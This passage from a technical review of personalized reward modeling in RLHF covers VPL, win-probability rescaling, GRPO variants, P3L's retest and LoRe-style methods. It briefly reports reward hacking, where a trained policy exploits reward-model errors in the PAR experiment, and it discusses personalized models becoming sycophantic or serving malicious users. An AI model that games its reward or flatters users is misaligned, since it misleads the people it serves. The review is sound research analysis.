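Poddar and colleagues' remedy starts from the BTL probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. They draw a comparison set $C$ of 1,000 states at random from the data used to train the policy. The new reward for a state $s$ is its average probability of beating the states in this set:

$$\tilde r(s, z) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s' \in C} \sigma\big(r(s, z) - r(s', z)\big).$$

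Any offset cancels, because both rewards in each difference use the same $z$. The effect on scale is easiest to see with three states that also form the comparison set, so that each state is compared with itself as well as with the other two. When the three rewards are evenly spaced, the middle state scores 0.5. For a user with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the top state scores

$$\frac{\sigma(2) + \sigma(1) + \sigma(0)}{3} = \frac{0.881 + 0.731 + 0.5}{3} = 0.704.$$

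The table adds a user whose rewards are ten times as large and one whose rewards are a tenth as large.

| Original rewards | New rewards | Original spread | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.475, 0.5, 0.525 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.296, 0.5, 0.704 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 | 20 | 0.67 |

The tenfold difference between the last two users shrinks to a factor of 1.6. But the first two users still differ by a factor of eight, because the logistic function is nearly a straight line near zero. Poddar and colleagues say that the new rewards have a consistent scale across latents, but only their upper and lower limits are consistent. The method shrinks large rewards without enlarging small ones. Leaving small rewards small may be desirable if they are small because the user is nearly indifferent, since enlarging them would mostly amplify the reward model's errors.

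When the reward gaps are very large, each probability is close to 0 or 1, and the new reward is roughly the share of the comparison set that the state beats. This is again the Borda count, but computed from one user's preferences instead of across a population.

### The link to self-play

Poddar and colleagues call this version VPL-SPO, after Self-Play Preference Optimization, which Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That method also rewards behavior by its win rate, but it compares each attempt with the policy's own recent attempts, usually a queue of 10 to 100, while VPL uses a fixed comparison set. As the policy improves, the attempts in the queue improve too, so an attempt that once won most comparisons may later lose them.

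The two methods also have different purposes. Swamy and colleagues wanted to handle cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward function can represent such a cycle, so they skip the reward model and ask a person or a preference model to compare whole attempts. VPL uses the form of the self-play reward but computes its probabilities from a reward model. For a given $z$, its new rewards always rank states in the same order as the old ones, so it cannot represent cycles. This may matter little, since cycles often come from pooling people who each have a consistent ranking, and the latent is meant to separate those people.

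### Four versions in the maze

Poddar and colleagues compared four ways of scaling rewards in the maze task, where a simulated robot has to reach the user's preferred location. The win-probability version had the highest success rate. They describe dividing by the mean reward as catastrophic, and both no scaling and dividing by the maximum as decent.

Dividing rewards by their mean fails because their offset is arbitrary. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1, so division leaves them unchanged. Subtracting 1.1 from each changes no BTL prediction, but the rewards become −1.1, −0.1 and 0.9, with a mean of −0.1. Division now gives 11, 1 and −9, so the worst state has become the best and the spread is ten times larger. If the mean is exactly zero, division is impossible.

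Normalization usually subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. This would turn both 0, 1, 2 and 0, 10, 20 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, removing the offset and the difference in scale. Poddar and colleagues call their method "batchnorm", but the formula they give divides by the mean, without subtracting it or using the standard deviation. Their experiment therefore doesn't compare win probabilities with the most obvious alternative, standard normalization.

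Poddar and colleagues describe scaling by the maximum as dividing all rewards in the dataset by the maximum reward for any latent. If this means one maximum for all users, a user whose rewards were ten times as large as another's would still have rewards ten times as large after the division. On the robot-arm task, this method performed about as well as using win probabilities, and they attribute this to the dataset having no poor trajectories. In their household tasks, the robot makes a single choice and takes the option with the highest reward, so scaling has no effect.

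### What win probabilities cost

The new rewards depend on which states are in the comparison set. Suppose two states have rewards of 8 and 10. If every comparison state has a reward of 0, their win probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.99995, and the policy gains almost nothing by moving from the first to the second. If every comparison state has a reward of 9, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. A random sample from the maze data may contain few states near a user's goal, and the reward would then be nearly flat over the last few steps.

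Flattening strong preferences can also change which decision is best. Suppose three states have rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and are again compared with one another. Their win probabilities are 0.256, 0.410 and 0.833. A robot can either reach the middle state for certain or take a gamble with a 20% chance of the top state and an 80% chance of the bottom one. Under the original rewards, the gamble is worth 2 on average and the certain option 1. With win probabilities as the rewards, the gamble is worth 0.372 and the certain option 0.410, so the robot chooses the certain option. This is a loss if the original gap of 10 reflected how the user answered, but not if it only reflected how long training lasted.

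Win probabilities don't show which user cares more. A BTL reward measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in a person's answers, so a careful user with mild tastes can get larger rewards than a hasty user with strong ones. Even perfectly measured choice rates would not solve this. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections that almost everyone would choose, one to an obvious spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. The choice rates are nearly the same, although the second correction matters far more.

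The limitation matters mainly when one output has to serve a group, rather than when each user gets a separate response. Suppose 60% of users prefer A with a reward gap of 2 and 40% prefer B with a gap of 5, and assume these gaps are comparable across users. The average reward favors B by 0.8, but the average probability of choosing A is 53%. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* makes the general point that single comparisons from many different users reveal the average choice probability, which can favor a different option from the average utility. Averaging win probabilities across users has the same bias toward a majority with mild preferences.

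Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers. The question made labeling roughly 6% to 10% slower. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The amounts help to compare one person's preferences across different requests. To combine labelers, however, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which makes everyone's preferences equally strong on average by convention. Their theory concerns a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't require comparisons between people.

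### When the reward competes with a penalty

In language-model training, scale affects the final policy as well as the path to it. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient, here called $\lambda$. For a prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, z) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(y, z)/\lambda\big).$$

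A constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are normalized, but doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and $\lambda = 1$. A user with a reward gap of 2 gets the preferred response 88% of the time, while a user with a gap of 20 gets it almost always. The second user's model also moves further from the starting model, toward responses that the reward model judges less reliably.

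Replacing these gaps with 0.41 and 0.67, the spreads from the earlier example, brings the two users closer together, to 60% and 66%. It also makes personalization much weaker for both, so developers would also have to lower $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the two users are at 98.3% and 99.9%.

Ordinary RLHF software does not correct for differences in reward scale between users. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, subtract one mean from all rewards and divide by one standard deviation, both taken from a calibration dataset. If one user's reward scale were ten times another's, it would still be ten times as large after this normalization.

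*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closely related to VPL's remedy on language models, though with one reward for all users. The method, Preference as Reward (PAR), sets a response's reward to its average probability of beating reference responses to the same prompt. Because responses are compared only within a prompt, a response to an easy question doesn't earn a higher reward merely because the question is easy. A single reference response was enough for good results.

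After Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one pass through the data, another language model compared its responses with those of the starting model. The win rates were adjusted for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
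| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Win rates near zero mean that training ruined the model. Fu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Standardization does not prevent this, because standardized rewards still have no upper limit. The unchanged reward might have done better with a stronger penalty, since raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate in a separate test. The experiment supports bounding the reward but does not test whether doing so treats users more equally. A personalized version of PAR would score both the response and its references under the user's $z$.

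### Normalizing by user or by group

Some training algorithms already remove differences in scale. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the rewards come from one user, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same update as rewards of 0, 10 and 20.

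Normalizing two users' rewards together can make training discourage a response that one of them prefers. Suppose six rewards from two users have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 7.3. If the first user's favorite response has a reward of 2, its normalized value is −0.48, so training discourages it. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) addresses this problem with PARPO, a method that separates general quality from personal preference. It compares the personal part with a baseline built from similar users' rewards and the user's own history.

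*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, P-GRPO. It divides users into groups and normalizes each reward by the running mean and standard deviation for the user's group. In the paper's motivating example, responses succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time for three groups. The average strength of the training signal under GRPO is then 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, an imbalance that Wang, Peters and colleagues say P-GRPO corrects. But putting each group's mean and standard deviation into P-GRPO's formula gives the same three numbers. The methods differ only when the rewards for a particular prompt depart from what is usual for the group. P-GRPO then gives more weight to prompts on which rewards vary more than usual.

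Wang and colleagues compared P-GRPO with VPL on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, by having a language model pick the next film a user watched. They divided the users into ten groups by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL was almost as accurate as P-GRPO on average, but its accuracy varied about twice as much between groups. Different reward scales probably don't explain this variation, because the reward for a correct answer was the same for everyone. In a separate test, assigning users to groups at random removed P-GRPO's advantage, so P-GRPO depends on meaningful groups.

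VRF's design limits reward scale, since no user's reward gap on a pair can exceed the largest gap among the shared basis rewards. But users with evenly spread weights can still have much smaller gaps than users who rely on one basis.

Developers could standardize VPL's rewards without using groups. For any value of $z$, they could score a fixed set of responses and compute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, which would take little computation in the language version. Standardizing would equalize the scales more fully than win probabilities do, but it would not put an upper limit on the reward, and it would give a nearly indifferent user the same influence on training as one with firm preferences.

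## Training one policy for all latents

A reward model only scores behavior, so VPL also trains a policy to produce it. All users share one policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, which chooses an action $a$ based on the current state $s$ and the user's latent $z$. When a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder infers $z$, and the policy uses it with no further training.

### From stored trajectories to a policy

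Poddar and colleagues train the policy offline, from recorded trajectories that contain states and actions but no rewards. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw one latent from the prior for each trajectory.
2. Score every state in the trajectory with the reward model under that latent. In the version with win probabilities, these replace the rewards.
3. Save the rewards and the latent with the trajectory.
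4. Train the policy on the labeled data by implicit Q-learning (IQL), with $z$ as an extra input.
5. At deployment, run the encoder on the new user's answers, draw $z$ from its output and give it to the policy.

The same walk to a red goal earns high rewards under the latent of someone who likes red and low rewards under the latent of someone who likes blue, so the policy can learn which latent goes with which goal.

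IQL learns only from actions in the recorded data. It estimates the return that follows each action and a value for each state. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with much more weight on those whose estimated return exceeds the state's value. With Poddar and colleagues' setting, the loss weights an underestimate of this value nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the value toward the returns of the better actions.

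Suppose half the recorded actions in some state go left, with a return of 0, and half go right, with a return of 1. The average return is 0.5, but IQL's value is 0.9. The return for going right is 0.1 above that value, and the return for going left is 0.9 below it. Each action is weighted by the exponential of ten times its difference, which gives $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ for right and $e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$ for left, so the policy goes right almost every time. Under a latent that reverses the returns, it goes left. The policy could not learn to go left if the data contained no such actions, so the data must contain good behavior for every type of user.

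In the robot-arm task, 5,000 recorded trajectories supply only 5,000 latents. Drawing new latents on every pass through the data would train the policy on many more, and the only extra computation would be rerunning the reward model.

### Latents from the prior and latents from users

The idea of conditioning a policy on an inferred latent comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. VPL's closest predecessor is PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls PEARL the landmark method for inferring tasks this way. PEARL's encoder takes recent steps of experience and their rewards as input, while VPL's takes a user's comparisons.

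PEARL trains its policy on latents drawn from the encoder's output for each training task, while VPL draws them from the prior. PEARL also uses the prior, but mainly to explore. According to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), when PEARL faces an unfamiliar task, it draws a latent from a standard Gaussian, keeps it for a whole episode, and then infers a better one from what happened.

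VPL trains the policy on latents sampled from the prior, which works only if they resemble the latents that the encoder gives to real users. If they don't, the reward model scores states under latents unlike those it was trained on, so the policy learns from arbitrary rewards. At deployment, the policy also receives a latent unlike any it was trained on.

Only the KL term keeps users' latents near the prior, and it has little effect when its weight is very small. VPL's GPT-2 models, for example, use a latent with 512 coordinates. The prior, a standard Gaussian, nearly always produces vectors with a length between 20 and 25, because the squares of the 512 coordinates add up to about 512. An encoder trained without the KL term might give every user a vector of length 2, or of length 200. The reward model could still predict choices perfectly from either, but the prior would practically never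 produce a latent like a real user's.

A normal KL weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose dog people have latents around 1.5 and cat people around −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. About 38% of draws from a standard Gaussian fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where only 2% of users are, so much of the policy's training goes to latents that few users have. This is wasteful, but it does less damage than failing to train on the latents that real users have.

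In the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues varied the KL weight between 0 and 1 and let the prior adjust to the data, which encouraged the prior and the encoder's latents to match. Their UltraFeedback models had a KL weight of zero, so training a policy for them on latents sampled from the prior would be risky, because nothing pushed the two distributions together. Developers could avoid this problem with PEARL's approach, running the encoder on the training users' answers and training the policy on the resulting latents, perhaps with a little noise to cover the gaps between users.

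### VPL's control results

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL in 2024 on simulated tasks with simulated users. In the maze task with two possible goals, VPL succeeded about as often as a policy trained with the true rewards. The ordinary BTL model averaged the two goals, and the policy trained on it went to the wrong place for both types of user.

In the robot-arm task, the policy must pick up a box and put it in one of two locations. The VPL policy usually chose the correct location, while policies trained on BTL or distributional rewards chose at random.

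The largest test of a trained policy was a maze with ten goals. VPL reached the users' goals more often than distributional preference learning, whose policy settled on a single goal. The extra goals also required a larger network, so for more than five users Poddar and colleagues replaced two hidden layers of 256 units with four of 1,024, which raised the number of weights between hidden layers from about 66,000 to 3.1 million.

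The household tasks have no trained policy, because built-in routines handle moving and grasping and the robot only has to choose a location. In one of these tasks, a test with 100 users, VPL clearly beat the baselines at choosing where to put a bowl. This result shows that the reward model can handle many different rankings, but the bowl can go in only five places, so the 100 users need at most five different behaviors.

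### P3L and the 2026 retest

In 2026, Kalra and colleagues published a much less favorable test of VPL, on longer and more complicated tasks. They were comparing it with their own method, P3L (Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning), which works as follows:

1. A network turns each trajectory into an embedding.
2. For every labeled pair, P3L subtracts the embedding of the rejected trajectory from that of the chosen one.
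3. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite.
4. A new user's answers determine a weight for each direction, by the formula described earlier.
5. The weighted sum of directions gives that user's reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

One version of P3L uses annotator IDs, as VPL does, and trains the embedding to place trajectories that the same person chose close together. The other learns its embedding from the trajectories alone. Users may not disagree along the main directions of that embedding, because trajectories can vary in ways nobody cares about.

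P3L runs a separate round of reinforcement learning for each new user instead of training a single policy. Each round took seven million steps in one environment and ten million in another.

Each simulated user cares about one objective. In MO-Highway, one user wants speed, another wants the right-hand lane, and a third wants no collisions. MO-Reacher has four users with different target positions for a robot arm. MO-Humanoid has five users, who each want a walking figure to do one of five things: move forward, move sideways, swing its left elbow, swing its right elbow, or save energy. In MO-Kitchen, two to four users each want a robot to do a different chore, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The users compare whole trajectories, up to 280 steps long, instead of single states.

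The table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's held-out choices, in percent, averaged over users and five runs.

| Environment | Single reward | VPL | P3L with IDs | P3L without IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Highway | 70.2 | 66.7 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| MO-Reacher | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| MO-Humanoid | 76.3 | 74.9 | 88.3 | 77.9 |
| MO-Kitchen, 2 chores | 50.0 | 50.4 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
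| MO-Kitchen, 3 chores | 53.2 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
| MO-Kitchen, 4 chores | 55.3 | 51.7 | 78.4 | 72.2 |

VPL did no better than a single reward for everyone, and the results for individual users suggest that it ignored $z$. In the two-chore kitchen, the single reward model averaged exactly 50% in every run, so the two users must disagree on every test pair. VPL averaged 50.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between runs, but its accuracy for each user separately varied by about 39 points. A model that ignores $z$ would produce this pattern because it would match the microwave user's preferences in some runs and the kettle user's in others, while its average stayed at 50%.

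The invalid encoder outputs mentioned earlier occurred on MO-Humanoid with contexts of 5 and 25 comparisons, and in the kitchen with 30. Kalra and colleagues reduced the contexts until training worked, to 1 comparison on MO-Humanoid and 20 in the kitchen. P3L had 250 answers per user on MO-Humanoid and up to 180 in the kitchen. One answer can divide five types of user into at most two groups, so VPL could not tell all five apart on MO-Humanoid.

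VPL may do poorly on MO-Humanoid partly because its input is so large. Each state is 376 numbers, and each trajectory in the preference data has 150 steps. If the encoder reads every state, five comparisons of two trajectories each add up to 564,000 numbers. P3L first compresses each trajectory into an embedding. Giving VPL the same embeddings would show whether its weakness here comes from variational inference or from how it represents trajectories.

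On MO-Reacher, Kalra and colleagues also trained VPL with contexts ranging from 6 to 600 comparisons. P3L reached about 90% accuracy with few comparisons or many, while VPL remained far behind even with 600. This result concerns VPL's fixed-size encoder.

VPL took 132 seconds to train on MO-Highway, 225 seconds on MO-Reacher and about five hours on MO-Humanoid. P3L took between 1 and 14 seconds, which cannot include training the policies, because ten million simulated steps on MO-Humanoid take far longer. For a service with many users, training a new policy for each one could soon take more than five hours in total.

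### Returns and the users behind the averages

The next table shows how well the policies performed on the users' true objectives. Kalra and colleagues trained VPL policies offline with IQL, as in the original work, and also online, with the policy acting in the environment as it learned. The kitchen figures are the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the user's chore.

| Environment | Single reward | VPL, offline | VPL, online | P3L with IDs | P3L without IDs |
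|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Highway | 4.3 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| MO-Reacher | 16.7 | 16.1 | 20.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| MO-Humanoid | −48.4 | −51.3 | −46.2 | −10.5 | −38.8 |
| MO-Kitchen, 2 chores | 27% | 36% | – | 83% | 33% |
| MO-Kitchen, 3 chores | 18% | 13% | – | 80% | 24% |
| MO-Kitchen, 4 chores | 0% | 10% | – | 66% | 5% |

The kitchen gives the fairest comparison of the rewards because every method used IQL there. P3L with IDs performed far better than the others. In the four-chore version, VPL opened the microwave in 41% of episodes for the user who wanted it opened, and never completed any of the other three chores.

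VPL has the highest average on MO-Highway. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to offline training rather than to VPL's reward, since an online policy with the same reward scored only 4.4. That is plausible, but they did not train an offline policy on P3L's rewards in this environment. VPL's lead over P3L with IDs comes entirely from the user who wants to avoid collisions (−6.2 against −11.0). The single reward did almost as well for that user (−6.3), so personalization explains little of the lead.

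The reported spreads are very large, for example 8.4 ± 15.1 for VPL on MO-Highway and −10.5 ± 169.4 for P3L on MO-Humanoid, but they mostly reflect differences between users rather than uncertainty. The 15.1 is the standard deviation of the three users' average returns, which were 2.2, 29.2 and −6.2. On MO-Humanoid, the energy-saving user scores between −390 and −348 with every method, while the others score near or above zero. Averages of returns in such different units are hard to interpret, so the results for each user are more informative. Some of those also varied a lot between runs and episodes, such as P3L with IDs, which scored 75 ± 70 for the user who wants sideways movement.

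Kalra and colleagues then left one user out of training and tested on that user, with 30 answers to identify the new preference. On MO-Reacher, VPL averaged 42.3% accuracy, P3L with IDs 100%, and P3L without IDs 94.3%. The same three averages on MO-Highway were 42.7%, 81.3% and 78.0%. For one of the left-out MO-Reacher users, VPL predicted every choice incorrectly in all five runs. Some goals in this task lie in opposite directions, so a model that keeps applying the training users' preferences can get every choice wrong. P3L can represent such a user because it keeps the opposite of each direction it finds.

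These results are a serious warning about VPL in long control tasks, but they don't overturn the 2024 findings. Kalra and colleagues did not rerun the maze or the robot-arm task. They were also testing VPL as a rival to their own method, although they tried several context sizes for it.

### Why accurate rewards can produce a poor policy

Accuracy on held-out comparisons counts every pair equally, whereas a policy is trained to maximize reward, so the behavior ranked highest matters most. For example, 100 possible behaviors form 4,950 pairs. A reward model that puts the worst behavior first but orders the other 99 correctly gets only 99 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 98%, but a policy that maximizes its reward chooses the worst behavior. A model that ranks the best behavior first and orders the rest at random has an accuracy of about 51%, but a policy that maximizes its reward chooses the best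 behavior.

Both kinds of mismatch appear in Kalra and colleagues' results. In the two-chore kitchen, P3L without IDs predicted 90.4% of choices correctly and its policy succeeded in 33% of episodes, while VPL predicted 50.4% correctly and succeeded in 36%. The mismatch was more extreme for two of the left-out users in MO-Reacher. VPL's accuracy was 0% for the first user and 100% for the second, yet the first user's policy was better, with a return of 21.6 against 17.5.

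Held-out pairs also usually come from the same source as the training pairs. As a policy improves, it reaches states that the recorded behavior rarely visits, where nobody has checked the reward. A conditioned policy can also fail by ignoring $z$, even when the reward model uses it. A simple check is to give the policy another user's latent. If the original user is just as satisfied with the result, the policy is not personalized.

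In 2024, Poddar and colleagues measured how well VPL's language reward models predicted choices, but they did not train a language model on those rewards. Their results therefore don't show how well such training would work.

### Conditioned language models

Kim and Kim write down an objective for such a model, though they do not test it. In the notation of the previous section, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r(y, z) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x, z) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

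where the average is over users, prompts, responses from the policy, and latents from the encoder's distribution for each user. Taking latents from the encoder avoids VPL's mismatch with the prior. Kim and Kim contrast this with describing the user in the prompt of an unchanged model. Here the model itself learns to respond differently to different latents.

They also note that the objective extends to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement-learning step. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the best policy gives

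$$r(y, z) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term without } y.$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the BTL model. Putting the rest into the log-loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

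If a latent-conditioned reward model is used only to label which of two responses is chosen, neither the offset nor the scale of a user's rewards affects the loss. Users with large rewards therefore can't dominate training in the way described earlier.

Koo and colleagues trained a language model conditioned on the latent $z$ in the second stage of FedVPA-GP. For each prompt, the current model writes two responses, and the preference selector from the first stage picks one based on a client's latent. DPO then updates the model. A small network converts the latent into a vector of the same size as the model's token embeddings and adds it to them, so that $z$ can influence every layer. The latents come from the clients' data, so the policy trains on the kind of latent it will later receive.

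The resulting models won more comparisons than those of the other federated methods, but this is weak evidence for personalization, for two reasons. As explained earlier, the selector's published equations let the latent favor a position, A or B, rather than a kind of response. The GPT judge also gets the same instructions for both kinds of client, to choose the response that is "more helpful and harmless", so a model that improved equally for everyone would score well. Koo and colleagues do not report what happens when a helpfulness client gets a harmlessness client's latent.

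### Diffusion planners

Control systems can also condition a planner, which proposes whole trajectories, instead of a policy, which picks one action at a time. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory. *AlignDiff* (2023) conditions this process on target strengths for several attributes of behavior, such as speed. The planner generates candidate trajectories from the current state, and a second model estimates the strength of each attribute and guides the result toward the targets. The review *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024) reports tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, in which users' targets could change without retraining.

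AlignDiff learns its attribute model from human feedback, but each user has to state the targets directly because the method doesn't infer them from that user's comparisons. A latent from VPL's encoder could replace the targets, and the reward model conditioned on that latent could choose among the candidates. Kim and Kim suggest applying their encoder to control, and cite a 2025 paper by Ng and colleagues on adapting latent embeddings to human preferences in diffusion planners.

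### Flattery and malicious users

Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalized model could become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, or could serve people with harmful aims. Both risks follow from the training objective. If someone regularly prefers responses that agree with their opinions, a latent that represents this habit predicts their choices better, and a policy trained on the reward will agree with them. A single reward model also learns from such choices, but the choices of people with opposite opinions partly cancel out, a protection that is lost when each user has a separate latent. Koo and colleagues similarly warn of "filter bubbles", in which a model reinforces a user's harmful biases.

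Poddar and colleagues suggest letting the system's designer list topics on which the model must follow more universal values instead of personalizing. They take the idea from Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. The system would have to recognize these topics reliably and have a suitable default for them. Setting $z$ to zero may not provide a suitable default, especially if the model was trained without a KL term, because zero then need not correspond to any real user. A separate reward model trained on everyone's labels would be safer, although it would favor the majority.

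They also suggest using the distribution of latents to detect rare behavior, which again requires a prior that describes real users. Even with such a prior, an unusual latent could belong to a harmless person with minority tastes, and a malicious user could answer the initial questions like anyone else. Another of their proposals is that a model refuse to answer when it cannot resolve its uncertainty about a user's preferences. That might help against attacks that exploit conflicting preferences, but it would not stop someone whose harmful preferences are clear.

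## Other ways to fit a new user, and tests with real raters

An encoder is one way to adapt a reward model to a new user. Other methods use the same user's comparisons to fit a few weights, update part of a language model, or write a description of the user. The table compares the work each method does for a new user. All of them must also run a language model over the user's comparisons at least once.

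| Approach | What represents the user | Work for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (VPL) | A latent vector | One pass through a small network |
| Weights over shared rewards (LoRe, PReF) | A few weights | An optimization |
| Meta-learned starting point (MRM) | A few weights | One or a few gradient steps |
| Comparisons in the prompt | The comparisons themselves | None in advance, but a longer input for every prediction |
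| Test-time training (P-TTT) | Changes to some of the model's weights | One pass through the language model |
| Written description (PLUS, SynthesizeMe) | A short text | Text generation, with up to hundreds of model calls in SynthesizeMe |

### A few weights over shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared basis rewards, the design that VRF later combined with an encoder. Their method has four steps:

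1. A frozen, pretrained reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers.
2. A learned matrix turns these numbers into a few basis rewards.
3. Training fits the matrix and the weights of all training users together. The loss averages over each user's labels, so people who labeled many pairs don't dominate.
4. For a new user, the matrix stays fixed. An optimizer finds the weights, non-negative and summing to one, that best fit the user's answers.

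Suppose LoRe has two basis rewards, one that scores dogs 2.2 above cats and one that scores them 2.2 below. After a single answer for dogs, the best fit puts all the weight on the first reward and predicts dogs with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule gives 0.82 because it allows for the chance that the answer was a mistake. LoRe's prediction is therefore too confident after one answer, but the fit improves as answers accumulate. If a user picks dogs in 75 of 100 comparisons, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the predicted probability is 0.75. An encoder trained on short contexts is not guaranteed to improve in this way when given long ones.

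PReF also fits weights over shared rewards. According to Lee and colleagues, it initializes the basis rewards with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table of numbers, and it penalizes large weights. The penalty acts like a Gaussian prior. For example, with a single basis reward whose dog-cat gap is 2.2 per unit of weight, and a penalty of half the squared weight, one answer for dogs gives a predicted probability of 0.76 that the user prefers dogs, and ten give 0.94. Without this penalty or LoRe's limits, a single answer would push the weight toward infinity.

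Fitting the weights is much slower than running VPL's encoder. Lee and colleagues calculate that PReF would need more than 30 hours to fit a million users. But the fits can run in parallel, and each takes about a tenth of a second, much less time than a user spends answering. The difference in speed matters mainly if a system refits everyone after each new answer.

### A starting point for quick updates

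LoRe learns nothing about where a new user's fit should begin. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting point itself. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), also uses a weighted sum of shared rewards, usually just two, and repeats these steps:

1. Take two training users and split each one's labels, 10% for adapting and 90% for checking.
2. Start from the shared weights $w_0$ and take one gradient step on the adapting labels, $w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_0)$.
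3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights $w_u$ on the checking labels.
4. Change $w_0$ and the shared rewards so that this loss would have been lower.

The gradient in step 4 passes through step 2, so training improves the predictions made after adapting, rather than those of the starting weights. Fitting a new user takes only the gradient step. If the dog-cat gap is $2.2w$ and $w_0 = 0$, one answer for dogs moves the weight by $1.1\alpha$. A step size of 0.63 then gives a prediction of 0.82, the same as Bayes' rule. The learned starting weights and step size therefore act partly as a prior.

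In the PRISM experiments, however, the steps may have been too small to personalize much. Cai and colleagues report one step with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. With two shared rewards whose gaps are 2.2 and −2.2, this step could move a prediction only from 0.5 to 0.501. Unless MRM's shared rewards are hundreds of times larger, all users get nearly the same predictions, and any gain over a single reward comes from better training of the shared part.

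During training, MRM also gives more weight to users whose loss stays high after the model adapts to them. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on PRISM by 0.3 to 0.4 points, while removing the meta-learning lowered it by 1.7 to 1.8 points.

MRM predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the tenth of PRISM users it served worst. Cai and colleagues associate such low scores with unusual or inconsistent preferences, but luck could also produce them. If every user had nine test pairs, about the average in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average about 37% by chance alone.

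### Comparisons in the prompt

The simplest approach, in-context learning, puts the user's past comparisons in the prompt before the response to be scored, with the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison labeled. Adding a new comparison requires no training, but the model must process the whole history again for each prediction, and a long history may not fit in the context window.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the labels. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on simulated users with four comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of these comparisons, keeping only swaps after which every user type that fitted the new labels would prefer the other target response. A model that used the labels correctly would therefore change its prediction every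 time. Only 14% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap changed.

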